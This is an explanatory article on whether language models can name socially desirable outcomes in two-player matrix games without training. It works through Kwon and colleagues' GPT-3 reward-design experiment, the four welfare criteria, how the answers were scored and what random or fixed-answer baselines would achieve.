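# Can language models select socially desirable outcomes in games without training?

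## Matrix games and four criteria for a good outcome

A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. People mostly use these models to answer questions and carry out instructions. Some of the questions involve more than one party, such as how to split a cost, whether to share data with a rival, or which of two plans suits both sides. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, includes very small games that reduce situations like these to a few numbers. A person can show a model the numbers and ask which outcome would be best for the two players together.

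Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) tested that question on OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Reward Design with Language Models*, and other groups have since tested newer models on similar games. Games this small are useful because anyone can work out the right answer by hand. But the right answer depends on how "best" is defined, and the usual definitions can lead to different answers.

### Two players, four outcomes

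In a matrix game, two players each pick one action at the same time, and a table gives both payoffs for every combination of actions. Osborne (2004), in the textbook chapter *Nash Equilibrium*, explains that "at the same time" means each player chooses once and for all, without knowing the other's action. If each player has two actions, the table has four cells. Each cell is a joint outcome, meaning a pair of actions with its pair of payoffs. The row player's payoff comes first, so (3,0) means 3 for the player who chooses the row and 0 for the player who chooses the column.

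The Prisoner's Dilemma is the best known of these games. In Osborne's version, the police hold two suspects in separate cells. If both keep quiet, each spends a year in prison. If only one informs, the informer goes free and the other serves four years. If both inform, each serves three years. Keeping quiet counts as cooperating with the other suspect, and informing counts as defecting.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
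|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | (2,2) | (0,3) |
| Defect | (3,0) | (1,1) |

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only if both go after it, while either can catch a hare alone.

| Stag Hunt | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | (4,4) | (0,3) |
| Hare | (3,0) | (2,2) |

In the Battle of the Sexes, two people want to spend the evening together, but the row player would rather hear Bach and the column player would rather hear Stravinsky.

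| Battle of the Sexes | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Bach | (2,1) | (0,0) |
| Stravinsky | (0,0) | (1,2) |

In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. Each wants the other to swerve, and if neither does, they crash.

| Chicken | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | (2,2) | (1,3) |
| Straight | (3,1) | (0,0) |

The Chicken payoffs come from Kwon and colleagues' example prompts. The other three sets are standard illustrations. The payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes match Osborne's, and those for the Stag Hunt are ranked in the same order as in his variant about two countries deciding whether to arm.

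A Nash equilibrium is an outcome from which neither player gains by changing only their own action. Finding one means checking each cell to see whether either player would gain by switching. At (2,2) in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the row player can move from 2 to 3 by switching to Defect, so (2,2) is not an equilibrium. At (0,3) the row player gains by switching, from 0 to 1, and at (3,0) the column player does. At (1,1) either player would lose a point by switching. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although both players would prefer (2,2).

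The same checks give two equilibria in each of the other games: (4,4) and (2,2) in the Stag Hunt, the two evenings together in the Battle of the Sexes, and the two outcomes in Chicken where exactly one driver swerves. If players can randomise, each of these three games has one more equilibrium, which can be a poor one. For the Battle of the Sexes, Garrido-Merchán (2026) calculates in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* that randomising players fail to meet five times in nine and average 2/3 each, less than either would get by agreeing to the other's choice. The tables below follow Kwon and colleagues in leaving out randomising.

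The definition of an equilibrium does not require it to be a good outcome. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a Prisoner's Dilemma a hundred times. They seem to have valued the game as a counterexample to the idea that Nash equilibria are the natural solutions of a game, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997).

### Four meanings of "best"

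Kwon and colleagues used four criteria, or rules for deciding which joint outcomes count as socially desirable. In outcome s, the row player's payoff is u₁(s) and the column player's payoff is u₂(s).

- Total welfare picks the outcome with the greatest sum of payoffs, so it maximises u₁(s) + u₂(s). Another name for it is utilitarian welfare.
- Equality picks every outcome in which both players get the same: u₁(s) = u₂(s).
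- Maximin picks the outcome whose lower payoff is highest, so it maximises min{u₁(s), u₂(s)}. Kwon and colleagues call it Rawlsian fairness, after the philosopher John Rawls.
- Pareto-optimality picks every outcome that nobody can improve on for one player without making the other worse off. Formally, s passes if no other outcome t has u₁(t) ≥ u₁(s) and u₂(t) ≥ u₂(s) with at least one of the two strictly greater.

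Applied to the four games, the criteria give the following correct outcomes. The Nash equilibria stand alongside for comparison.

| Game | Total welfare | Equality | Maximin | Pareto-optimal | Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | (2,2) | (2,2), (1,1) | (2,2) | (2,2), (0,3), (3,0) | (1,1) |
| Stag Hunt | (4,4) | (4,4), (2,2) | (4,4) | (4,4) | (4,4), (2,2) |
| Battle of the Sexes | (2,1), (1,2) | both (0,0) cells | (2,1), (1,2) | (2,1), (1,2) | (2,1), (1,2) |
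| Chicken | (2,2), (1,3), (3,1) | (2,2), (0,0) | (2,2) | (2,2), (1,3), (3,1) | (1,3), (3,1) |

Ties are common here. Three of the four Chicken outcomes sum to 4, so total welfare rules out only the crash. A model that names (3,1) as an outcome with the greatest total is right, even if (2,2) looks friendlier.

Equality requires only that the two payoffs in a cell match. It doesn't compare cells, so it accepts bad outcomes as readily as good ones, and a model can apply it perfectly and still recommend something that neither player wants. Mutual defection meets the criterion, and so does the crash in Chicken. In the Battle of the Sexes, equality selects only the two (0,0) cells, in which each person attends a concert alone. In a game where no cell has matching payoffs, it would select nothing.

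Pareto-optimality is also undemanding because it rules out waste but doesn't depend on how payoffs are divided. The outcome (3,0) in the Prisoner's Dilemma is Pareto-optimal because any change that helps the exploited player leaves the exploiter worse off. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2026) explains that welfare economists distinguish efficiency, which is about reaching some Pareto-optimal state, from equity, which is about which of those states to prefer.

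Papers on language models sometimes treat a game as having only one Pareto optimum. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) equates a Pareto optimum with the socially efficient outcome. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) lists mutual cooperation as the Pareto optimum of a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs (3,3), (0,5), (5,0) and (1,1), although (0,5) and (5,0) are also Pareto-optimal. This simplification matters little in a Stag Hunt, but it would mislead anyone marking a model's answers to the question "which outcomes are Pareto-optimal?"

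An outcome with the greatest total payoff is always Pareto-optimal, because any outcome that gave one player more and the other no less would have a higher total. At least one of the outcomes selected by maximin is also Pareto-optimal, but the others may not be. For example, maximin ranks (2,2) and (5,2) equally because the lower payoff is 2 in both, although (5,2) is better for one player and no worse for the other.

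The maximin criterion is different from a player's maximin value, which is the highest payoff that player can guarantee whatever the other does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating guarantees 0 and defecting guarantees 1, so a player who wants the highest guaranteed payoff defects, whereas the maximin criterion picks mutual cooperation. GPT-3 conflated the two when Kwon and colleagues had it define Rawlsian fairness.

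Three of the four criteria, total welfare, equality and maximin, also assume that one player's payoffs can be compared with the other's. In Osborne's chapter, a payoff expresses only how a player ranks the outcomes, so 3, 2, 1 and 100, 0, −2 describe the same preferences. Nash equilibrium and Pareto-optimality depend only on these rankings, but the other three criteria also depend on the size of the numbers. For example, multiplying the column player's payoffs in the Battle of the Sexes by ten turns the two good outcomes into (2,10) and (1,20). Neither player's ranking changes, and both outcomes are still equilibria. The two outcomes were tied on both total welfare and maximin, but now total welfare selects (1,20) and maximin selects (2,10). Asking a model for the greatest total only makes sense if a point for one player is worth the same as a point for the other, and tests in this area generally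 assume that it is.

### A game that separates the criteria

Total welfare and maximin select the same outcomes in each of the four classic games except Chicken, so these games are poorly suited to distinguishing the two criteria. The pattern seems to hold on a larger scale. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that three welfare measures (the sum, the lower payoff, and a product of the players' gains) pick the same outcomes in 90% of its scenarios. When the criteria coincide, a correct answer is weak evidence that the model applied the one in the prompt, because the model may favour one kind of outcome and name it regardless of the prompt.

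A game with less tidy numbers does better:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | (8,1) | (2,2) |
| Bottom | (4,3) | (1,7) |

The payoffs sum to 9 and 4 in the top row and 7 and 8 in the bottom row, so total welfare selects (8,1). Equality selects (2,2), the only outcome with matching payoffs. The lower payoffs, in the same order, are 1, 2, 3 and 1, so maximin selects (4,3). An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome makes one player better off without making the other worse off. Only (2,2) fails this test, because (4,3) is better for both players. The outcomes (8,1) and (1,7) each give one player a payoff that no other outcome matches, and any move away from (4,3) leaves one player worse off.

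So a model that names (4,3) here is right by one criterion and wrong by another. People who agree on the arithmetic may still disagree about which outcome is better, because (8,1) produces the larger total while (4,3) leaves nobody with less than 3. Rosenfeld and Xu point out that simply adding up the payoffs also involves a judgement about how benefits should be distributed, since it gives everyone's gains equal weight.

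The game is also an asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma, with (4,3) as the mutual cooperation outcome. The row player does better with Top whatever the column player does (8 against 4, or 2 against 1), and the column player does better with Right whatever the row player does (2 against 1, or 7 against 3). If both follow their own interest, they reach (2,2), the only outcome that is not Pareto-optimal. Total welfare is highest at (8,1), where the row player exploits the column player, rather than at (4,3).

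That can happen in a symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma too. Mutual cooperation has the greatest total only if its payoff is at least the average of what the exploiter and the exploited get. Some writers include this condition in the definition of the game, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The Prisoner's Dilemma used here meets it, since 2 is more than the average of 3 and 0. The "harsh" version in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* does not, since mutual cooperation pays 3 each, for a total of 6, while a lone defector gets 7 and the victim 0, for a total of 7. "Cooperate" and "maximise total welfare" are therefore different instructions, and whether they lead to the same cell depends on the payoffs.

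### Putting the question to a model

A prompt is the text that a person gives a model. For a matrix game, it usually lists the joint outcomes with their payoffs and ends with a question. Kwon and colleagues labeled the outcomes A to D and asked, for example, which result in the greatest total welfare. A prompt may also ask the model to write out its reasoning steps before it answers, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting.

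A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction but no worked examples, while a few-shot prompt would also include a few solved games. "Without training" here means that the model gets no examples of the task and that nobody adjusts its weights (the internal numbers that training sets) for it. The model may still have seen some of the games before. Kwon and colleagues suspect that GPT-3's training data included the classic ones, which is plausible because many textbooks print them. A correct answer about the Prisoner's Dilemma could therefore come from memory rather than from adding up the payoffs. Memory is much less likely to help with a game whose payoffs are (8,1), (2,2), (4,3) and (1,7).

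What the model controls also matters a great deal. A selector is a model that names a joint outcome for both players, so it can pick any of the four cells. It has the role of the "social planner" in welfare economics, a real or imaginary figure who ranks outcomes on society's behalf. A player is a model that controls only one side's action. It can pick a row, but the other side's action determines the cell within that row. Cobben and colleagues write prompts for players. In one, a defence minister negotiating with a rival state describes the consequences of limiting or accelerating autonomous weapons, and the model has to choose for the minister's side alone.

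In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a model can correctly select (2,2) as the outcome with the greatest total and still defect when it plays the game. Suppose it is the row player and is told to earn as much as it can. If the column player cooperates, defecting earns 3 and cooperating earns 2. If the column player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting is one point better either way, even if the model knows that (2,2) is the best joint outcome. Defection therefore wouldn't contradict its earlier answer or show that it had failed to identify the good outcome. Cooperation, likewise, wouldn't show that it had compared the totals.

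Suppose instead that the player wants the highest total payoff. Each cell is then worth the sum of its two payoffs, which is 4 when both players cooperate, 3 when only one does and 2 when both defect. Cooperating is now better whether the other player cooperates (4 against 3) or defects (3 against 2). In this game, the cooperator and the defector face the same payoffs and differ only in their aims.

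Wanting a good outcome for both players is not always enough to reach it. In the Stag Hunt, the sums are 8, 3, 3 and 4. If the other hunter goes after a hare, hunting hare too brings the total to 4, while hunting stag leaves it at 3. A player who wants the greatest total should therefore hunt hare if the partner seems likely to, even knowing that (4,4) has the greatest total. In the Battle of the Sexes, two considerate players might each go to the concert the other prefers, and both would spend the evening alone.

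## The 2023 experiment that asked GPT-3 to name the good outcomes

Kwon and colleagues mainly wanted an easier way to tell a reinforcement-learning agent what to aim for, rather than to study game theory. In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) acts, receives a number (the reward) for how well it did, and adjusts itself to get a higher reward next time. Someone has to write the rule that sets the reward, which is hard for many goals.

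The paper's example is an agent that negotiates salaries. A working mother who needs a livable wage may want it to be stubborn, while a new hire who hopes to get on well with the company may want it to be more versatile. Versatility has no obvious formula. Developers can instead train on labelled examples of the behaviour they want, but that takes a lot of data, and they would have to start again for a user with a different goal.

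Kwon and colleagues' alternative was to have the user describe the goal in words, or show a few examples of it, and let a language model judge whether the agent had met it. The process runs as follows:

1. The agent acts, for example by completing a negotiation.
2. A program turns what happened into text and puts it in a prompt, together with a description of the task, the user's goal and a question about whether the agent met that goal.
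3. The language model replies.
4. Another program converts the reply into 1 for yes or 0 for no.
5. The agent receives this number as its reward, updates its weights and tries again.

The experiment trains only the agent. The language model's weights stay fixed, so its judgments depend on its earlier training and the prompt.

Kwon and colleagues tried this on three tasks. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. DealOrNoDeal is a longer negotiation over books, hats and balls. The prompts for both tasks included examples of what the user wanted. The third task, matrix games, used goals with well-known names, such as "Pareto-optimality". Kwon and colleagues expected these terms to have appeared in GPT-3's training data, so the name might be enough without any examples.

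The matrix games also departed from the usual process of asking GPT-3 about each outcome as the agent reached it. Because Kwon and colleagues had limited resources for querying GPT-3, they showed it all four outcomes of a game, asked which ones met the criterion, and saved the answers to use as rewards later. GPT-3 therefore selected outcomes, and its answers can be judged separately from the agents that later learned from them.

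### The prompt, piece by piece

Each prompt describes a game between two players, P1 and P2, who can choose one of four options, lettered A to D. Each option gives a pair of actions and the payoff to each player. In the Chicken prompt, option B states that if P1 takes action 1 and P2 takes action 2, P1 gets 1 and P2 gets 3. The actions are identified only by number, and the prompt doesn't include the name "Chicken" or a story about drivers. GPT-3 therefore couldn't use the game's name to recall a textbook answer, although it could still have recognised the game from its payoffs. Kwon and colleagues chose the multiple-choice layout because they found that it improved performance.

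The next part of the prompt is a question that names the criterion, followed by the phrase "Let's think step by step". Kwon and colleagues took this phrase from Takeshi Kojima and colleagues, who had used it in 2022 to get models to write out intermediate reasoning. The prompt ends with an unfinished definition for GPT-3 to complete. Only the question and the unfinished definition change between criteria.

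| Criterion | Question | Unfinished definition |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | Which option(s) result in the greatest total welfare? | Total welfare is |
| Equality | Which option(s) result in equality of rewards? | Equality of rewards is |
| Maximin | Which option(s) result in Rawlsian fair rewards? | Rawlsian fairness is |
| Pareto-optimality | Which option(s) are Pareto-optimal? | An outcome is Pareto-optimal if |
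| None (No Objective baseline) | Which option(s) should P1 and P2 select? | None |

The unfinished definition suits GPT-3, the model Kwon and colleagues used, because it continues whatever text it receives. The user supplied only the criterion's name, so to continue naturally, GPT-3 had to define the criterion, apply it to the payoffs and then name the options that met it. A wrong answer could come from a wrong definition (as with Rawlsian fairness, which GPT-3 got only partly right) or from a mistake in applying a correct one.

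The wording "option(s)" meant that GPT-3 had to work out how many options to name as well as which ones. More than one outcome is correct in ten of the sixteen combinations of game and criterion. For Chicken, the correct options are A, B and C for both total welfare and Pareto-optimality, A and D for equality, and only A for maximin.

The control was the No Objective baseline, whose prompt lists the same options but asks only what P1 and P2 should select. This prompt also leaves out the step-by-step phrase and the unfinished definition, so the missing criterion is not the only difference between it and the other prompts.

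Kwon and colleagues presented each game in a regular version and a scrambled version, which randomly reassigned the payoffs among the pairs of actions. In their Chicken example, (3,1) moved to option A, (2,2) to B and (1,3) to C, while (0,0) stayed at D. The same payoffs still met each criterion, but some of the correct letters changed.

### One model, three seeds and a game used twice

Kwon and colleagues used text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, with its temperature set to 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words. At 0 the model always picks the most likely continuation, so the same prompt should produce the same reply.

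They report results across three random seeds, which are starting values for the parts of an experiment that depend on chance. Because the temperature was 0, the seeds probably affected the scrambling and the agents' training more than they affected GPT-3's answers to a fixed prompt. Three seeds are therefore weaker evidence about the model than three new sets of games would have been.

Kwon and colleagues read GPT-3's replies and recorded the answers by hand, because the format varied too much for a program to handle. In the other two tasks, a program could look for "Yes" or "No". Reading by hand is practical with so few questions, but it leaves some room for judgement when a reply is unclear.

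A more serious concern is that the researchers tuned the prompt on the Battle of the Sexes, one of the four games they tested it on. They tried different descriptions of that game, with and without chain-of-thought prompting, kept a version that gave accurate results, and used its structure for all four games. The prompt was still zero-shot, but people who knew the right answers had chosen its wording.

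### How often GPT-3 was right

GPT-3's mean labelling accuracy was 0.61 when the prompt named a criterion and 0.19 for the No Objective baseline. By Kwon and colleagues' calculation, the baseline did little better than random guessing. A reply that included any wrong outcome scored 0. The chance levels they report imply that a reply with some of the correct outcomes and no wrong ones earned partial credit.

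They also report an improvement of 48% for the version of the games with the regular order and 36% for the version with the scrambled order. The paper writes these as percentages, but they are percentage points. The overall rise from 0.19 to 0.61 is 42 points, which is the average of 48 and 36, whereas the relative improvement would be far larger because 0.61 is more than three times 0.19. The match also suggests that 0.61 and 0.19 are averages over both versions. If the baseline scored 0.19 in each, GPT-3 would have scored about 0.67 with the regular order and 0.55 with the scrambled one.

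Naming the criterion made a large difference, and GPT-3 could often find the right outcomes without any examples. But it was still far from reliable, even though each question required only a few small sums or comparisons. A person with a pencil would probably score close to 1. GPT-3 did much better on the other tasks, with a labelling accuracy of 0.91 in the Ultimatum Game and 0.9 in DealOrNoDeal. This comparison is loose, because in those tasks GPT-3 had examples and only had to answer yes or no.

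The scores also varied a lot. Kwon and colleagues report averages of 0.61 ± 0.41 and 0.19 ± 0.29. Scores can only range from 0 to 1, so a spread of 0.41 suggests that GPT-3 did very well on some questions and very badly on others. Someone who asked it about a new game would probably have got an answer that was either correct or useless, and would have had to check which.

Tuning the prompt on the Battle of the Sexes, one of the test games, could explain part of GPT-3's improvement over the baseline, but not all of it. If all sixteen combinations of game and criterion counted equally and GPT-3 scored a perfect 1 on the four from that game, it would have averaged about 0.48 on the other twelve. With the same weighting, the baseline could have averaged at most 0.25 on those twelve, even if it had scored 0 on every Battle of the Sexes question. GPT-3's average of 0.61 is still probably a little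 higher than the same prompt would have scored on four games that nobody had used for tuning.

### Agents trained on GPT-3's answers

Kwon and colleagues then used the saved answers to train agents. Each agent picked one of the four joint outcomes and received a reward of 1 if GPT-3 had named that outcome and 0 if it hadn't. The agents trained for 500 steps using a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard method that estimates how much reward each action brings.

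The agent chose both players' actions at once. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, it could pick mutual cooperation directly, with no opponent to exploit or be exploited by. The results show whether GPT-3's answers could steer an agent to a good outcome, but not whether an agent trained this way would cooperate with another player.

| Source of the agent's reward | Mean agent accuracy |
|---|---|
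| GPT-3, criterion named | 0.88 |
| GPT-3, No Objective baseline | 0.54 |
| The correct answers | 1.0 |

Agents trained on GPT-3's answers were always right for total welfare and equality and right 75% of the time for maximin and Pareto-optimality, an average of 0.88, as shown in the table. With four games, 75% corresponds to a correct outcome in three. These results are for the regular order only, whereas the labelling accuracy of 0.61 seems to cover both orders, so comparing the two figures somewhat exaggerates how much better the agents did than the answers they learned from.

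Kwon and colleagues explain that agents trained on GPT-3's answers could be more accurate than the answers themselves because an agent needs to learn only one correct outcome, while GPT-3 had to name all of them. In the Battle of the Sexes, for example, (2,1) and (1,2) both maximize total welfare. If GPT-3 names only (2,1), its answer is incomplete and loses credit. But the agent then earns a reward only at (2,1), so it learns to pick that outcome, which is correct.

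An agent can also sometimes reach a correct outcome after training on a wrong answer. Suppose GPT-3 is asked about maximin in Chicken and names both (2,2), which is correct, and (3,1), which isn't. The answer scores 0, but an agent trained on it earns the same reward at either outcome and may happen to settle on (2,2). This kind of luck probably helps explain why agents trained on the baseline's answers scored 0.54 when the answers themselves scored only 0.19.

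In the games described in the previous section, an agent that picked outcomes at random would be right about 45% of the time, because 29 of the 64 possible choices (four outcomes for each of sixteen combinations) are correct. The baseline's 0.54 is not far above that, but the 0.88 is well above it, so GPT-3's answers clearly carried useful information about the criteria.

A perfect score for equality is less impressive than it sounds, because the criterion also accepts outcomes that are equally bad for both players. In Chicken, for example, an agent that learned to crash every time would count as fully accurate.

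The relevant result is 0.88 for someone who wants an agent that ends up at an acceptable outcome, because incomplete answers are good enough for that purpose. The result for the answers themselves, 0.61, is more relevant to whether a language model can identify which outcomes are good.

### How far the result reaches

The experiment was small, with four games and four criteria making sixteen questions, or thirty-two with the scrambled versions. All four games are famous and have two actions per player. The experiment can't show how accuracy changes with larger numbers, less tidy payoffs or more options per player. It also doesn't include a game in which each criterion selects a different outcome.

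Kwon and colleagues also tested a smaller model, GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to GPT-3's 175 billion. GPT-2's labelling accuracy was 15 points lower on average. But they averaged over negotiating styles, so those results appear to come from DealOrNoDeal, not the matrix games.

The same goes for their test of how much the wording matters. They varied the prompt for one negotiating style, "Stubborn", where GPT-3's usual accuracy was 0.97. Replacing the word with synonyms such as "Headstrong" lowered accuracy to 0.91, and changing the explanations that came with the examples lowered it to 0.79. They concluded that the model can be quite robust to different prompts. That may not hold for the matrix games, where the prompt had no examples and little besides the criterion's name to guide GPT-3, so replacing "Rawlsian" with a synonym might have changed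 the results a great deal.

Kwon and colleagues conclude that a language model can identify well-known objectives and provide rewards that match them without examples. It is fair to say this was possible with a 2022-era model, but too strong to say GPT-3 did it dependably, because the average answer earned only 61% of the available credit on games it had probably seen before.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Text2Reward*, later had a language model turn a goal in ordinary language into a program that calculates the reward. The program can give graded rewards, while Kwon and colleagues' method was restricted to 1 and 0, which they listed as a limitation. For a matrix game, a program like this could add up each pair of payoffs and reward the largest total without arithmetic errors. But if the model misunderstood the criterion, as GPT-3 misunderstood Rawlsian fairness, the program would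 calculate the wrong rewards.

### Has anyone repeated it?

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the matrix-game test on a model from 2025 or 2026. An exact repeat is no longer possible through OpenAI's API, the interface developers use to send prompts to its models. OpenAI announced that text-davinci-002 would be unavailable there from January 4, 2024. The company also said it had no plans to release new models through its older text-completion interface and would focus on its chat interface. A chat model usually receives a whole message and writes a reply, so anyone repeating the test would probably have to reword the unfinished definition.

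Otherwise the test would be easy to repeat, because it needs only thirty-two short prompts plus the controls, and the correct answers fit in a small table. Perhaps researchers have assumed that newer models would pass too easily for the result to be worth publishing. That may well be true, but it's an assumption. The more useful version of the test would add unfamiliar payoffs and games in which the criteria favor different outcomes.

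Several later studies test something similar. *STEER* (2024) breaks economic reasoning into separate skills and tests each one. For matrix games, these skills include reading the correct payoff from the table for a given set of actions and avoiding strategies that are never a best response to what the other player does. A selector needs to read payoffs correctly, but it also has to compare outcomes from both players' points of view. A model could be good at avoiding bad strategies for one player without being able to make that comparison.

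According to the survey *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (2025), models such as GPT-4 struggled to choose the optimal strategy consistently in games with two actions per player. The underlying studies, from 2023 and 2024, tested models as players, so they don't show how well GPT-4 would have named the outcome with the greatest total payoff.

Cobben and colleagues use a measure that seems much closer to labelling accuracy for total welfare. They count how often models in zero-shot games reach an outcome with the greatest sum of payoffs, including ties. But their models are players, so a poor outcome doesn't show that a model misjudged which one was best. Kwon and colleagues' prompt avoids this ambiguity because GPT-3 wasn't playing the game.

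In *CoopEval* (2026), models play social dilemmas and also propose changes to them. These are games in which self-interest leads the players to an outcome that is worse for all of them than cooperating. A proposed change can be a contract or a mediator, a third party that players can let choose for them. The researchers then check whether cooperation has become stable, for example whether it is now a Nash equilibrium. Making cooperation stable is harder than naming the best outcome, because the model must also give each player a reason to go along with it. A model could therefore pass Kwon and colleagues' test and fail this one.

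*GTAlign* (2025) also uses welfare as a reward, but to train the language model itself. It compares rewards based on the user's welfare alone, the model's welfare alone, a weighted sum of the two, and a Cobb-Douglas function, which multiplies them so that a very low score for either side pulls the result down. The Cobb-Douglas reward produced the highest social welfare, with an average improvement of 7.2% across tasks. Because this result comes from a trained model, it doesn't help estimate how well an untrained model would select outcomes.

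The closest evidence on current models comes from *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026). In its experiments, a model chooses between two actions, one of which can benefit the group but leave the model with a net loss. The experiments measure separately whether the model understands which action has the higher payoff and whether it chooses that action. Comprehension was 100% for four models (Sol, Muse, Fable and Opus) and 99.7% for the fifth, Nemotron. These models would probably make few of the arithmetic mistakes that greatly reduced GPT-3's accuracy. Still, comparing the payoffs of two actions is easier than finding every Pareto-optimal outcome in a table, and it doesn't require understanding terms like "Rawlsian fairness".

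## How answers are scored and what the baselines show

GPT-3's score of 0.61 and the baseline's 0.19 both depend on how Kwon and colleagues marked replies to questions with more than one right answer. In the matrix games, a reply is a set of letters that stand for outcomes. It can be wrong because it includes an outcome that doesn't meet the criterion or leaves out one that does.

### What an incomplete answer earns

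A reply that includes any wrong outcome scores 0. For other replies, the paper reports "the LLM's accuracy" but doesn't specify how it scores a reply that leaves out some correct outcomes. Such a reply could get full credit, partial credit equal to the share of correct outcomes it lists, or no credit if the rule is exact match.

In Chicken, the options with the greatest total are A, B and C, and the rules give very different scores:

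| Reply | Full credit | Partial credit | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| A, B | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B, C, D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a model is certain that A is correct, thinks B is correct with probability p, and has ruled out the rest. Under full credit, naming A alone scores 1 whether or not B is correct, so adding B can only lower the score. Under partial credit, naming A alone scores 1 if B is wrong and 1/2 if B is right, which averages 1 − p/2. Naming both averages p, so adding B raises the expected score only if p is above 2/3. Under exact match, the threshold is 1/2.

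GPT-3 had no information about how its answers would be scored, so the scoring couldn't have influenced them. But under full or partial credit, a model that tends to give short answers will still score better than one that tends to give long answers, even if both are equally able to apply the criterion.

Models differ in how often they select the complete set of correct options. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gave 27 models questions on subjects such as law and biomedicine, each with at least two correct options. On average, 87.5% of the options that OpenAI's o3 named were right, but it gave exactly the correct set (an "exact match") on only 41.8% of questions, and no other model did better. Llama 3.1 70B had a slightly higher share of right options, 89.6%, but an exact-match score of only 17.9%, because it named about one option too few per question. When the prompt included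 the number of correct answers, average exact match for three models rose from 33% to 54%. Kwon and colleagues' wording, "option(s)", doesn't specify that number.

*FailureSensorIQ* (2025) found the opposite tendency on questions about sensors and equipment failures. Each question had two correct answers, but o3 named 2.4 options on average. Only 59% of those options were right, and its exact-match score was 20%. Kwon and colleagues' rule would give most of those replies 0. The questions in both benchmarks are much harder than adding up four pairs of small numbers, so the error rates don't apply to matrix games. They still show why a single score should be reported with the number of options the model named.

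### What guessing would score

The chance of guessing correctly also depends on how many outcomes the guess includes. If k of the four outcomes are correct, a guesser who picks one at random is right with probability k/4. A guesser who picks a random non-empty set avoids every wrong outcome with probability (2ᵏ − 1)/15, because 2ᵏ − 1 of the fifteen possible sets contain only correct outcomes. For total welfare in Chicken, where k is 3, these probabilities are 0.75 and 0.47.

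The first two columns below show the results of those formulas under full credit, using the payoff tables given earlier. Neither column matches the random scores that Kwon and colleagues published, shown in the last column.

| Criterion | One random option, full credit | Random non-empty set, full credit | Any random set, partial credit | Published random score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
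| Equality | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Maximin | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| Pareto-optimality | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.172 | 0.172 |

Kwon and colleagues do not explain how they drew their random answers, either in the paper or in the main README for their released code. The third column is therefore a reconstruction rather than their own calculation. It assumes that each option independently has an even chance of being in the reply, which makes sixteen equally likely sets, including the empty one. It also assumes partial credit. If k outcomes are correct, 2ᵏ of the sets contain no wrong outcomes. Those sets include half of the correct outcomes on average, so the expected score is 2ᵏ⁻¹/16. That is 0.0625 when one outcome is correct, 0.125 when two are and 0.25 when three are.

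This reproduces all four published figures to three decimal places, which would be unlikely if the assumptions were wrong. So an incomplete answer very probably earned partial credit. The match also suggests that the payoff tables used here have the same numbers of correct outcomes as those in the experiment.

On this reconstruction, guessing averages 0.125 over the sixteen questions. But a guesser who always named one option would average 0.25, above the No Objective baseline's 0.19, because the chance of being right is k/4 and a right answer earns 1/k. A fair chance level for a particular model would have to be based on a guesser who names as many options as the model usually does, and Kwon and colleagues do not report that number.

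The score that random guessing can reach also depends on the size of the test and the number of attempts. A single guesser's score varies around the average, and varies more on a small test. Yauney and Mimno (2024) argue in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* that when researchers try several prompts and keep the best, they should compare it with the best of an equal number of random guessers. If F(m) is the probability that one guesser gets at most m answers right, the probability that all t guessers do is F(m)ᵗ, which determines the expected best score. On a hundred yes-or-no questions, the best of ten guessers averages 57.5%, compared with 50% for a single guesser. In Yauney and Mimno's tests of small models, 22% of the results that beat ordinary chance failed to beat this higher baseline.

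Kwon and colleagues tuned their prompt on the Battle of the Sexes, so a good result on that game would be very little evidence by itself. All four of its questions have two correct options, so random guessing gets an average of two questions right. If the researchers tried ten wordings and each produced random guesses, the best would get about 3.5 right on average, and would get all four right nearly half the time. Ten is only an illustration, since the paper doesn't give the number of wordings they tried. The other three games don't have this problem, because the researchers didn't use them to choose the prompt.

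### A fixed answer that ignores the criterion

Random guessing is also a weak baseline. A stronger one is a model that picks one attractive outcome in each game and gives it as the answer regardless of the question. It would pick mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, (4,4) in the Stag Hunt, one of the shared evenings in the Battle of the Sexes, and both drivers swerving in Chicken.

Under partial credit, this habit would score an average of 0.63 across the sixteen questions, slightly more than GPT-3's 0.61. If the model named both shared evenings instead of one, it would score 0.72. These scores are high because the criteria overlap so much in these games. For instance, mutual cooperation is the only correct outcome for total welfare and maximin, one of two for equality and one of three for Pareto-optimality.

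An agent trained on these answers would reach a correct outcome in fifteen of the sixteen cases, or 0.94, compared with 0.88 for the agents trained on GPT-3's answers. Its one failure would be on equality in the Battle of the Sexes, where the players get equal payoffs only if they go to different events. The gap between 0.88 and random picking is therefore much weaker evidence than it first appears that GPT-3 applied the criteria.

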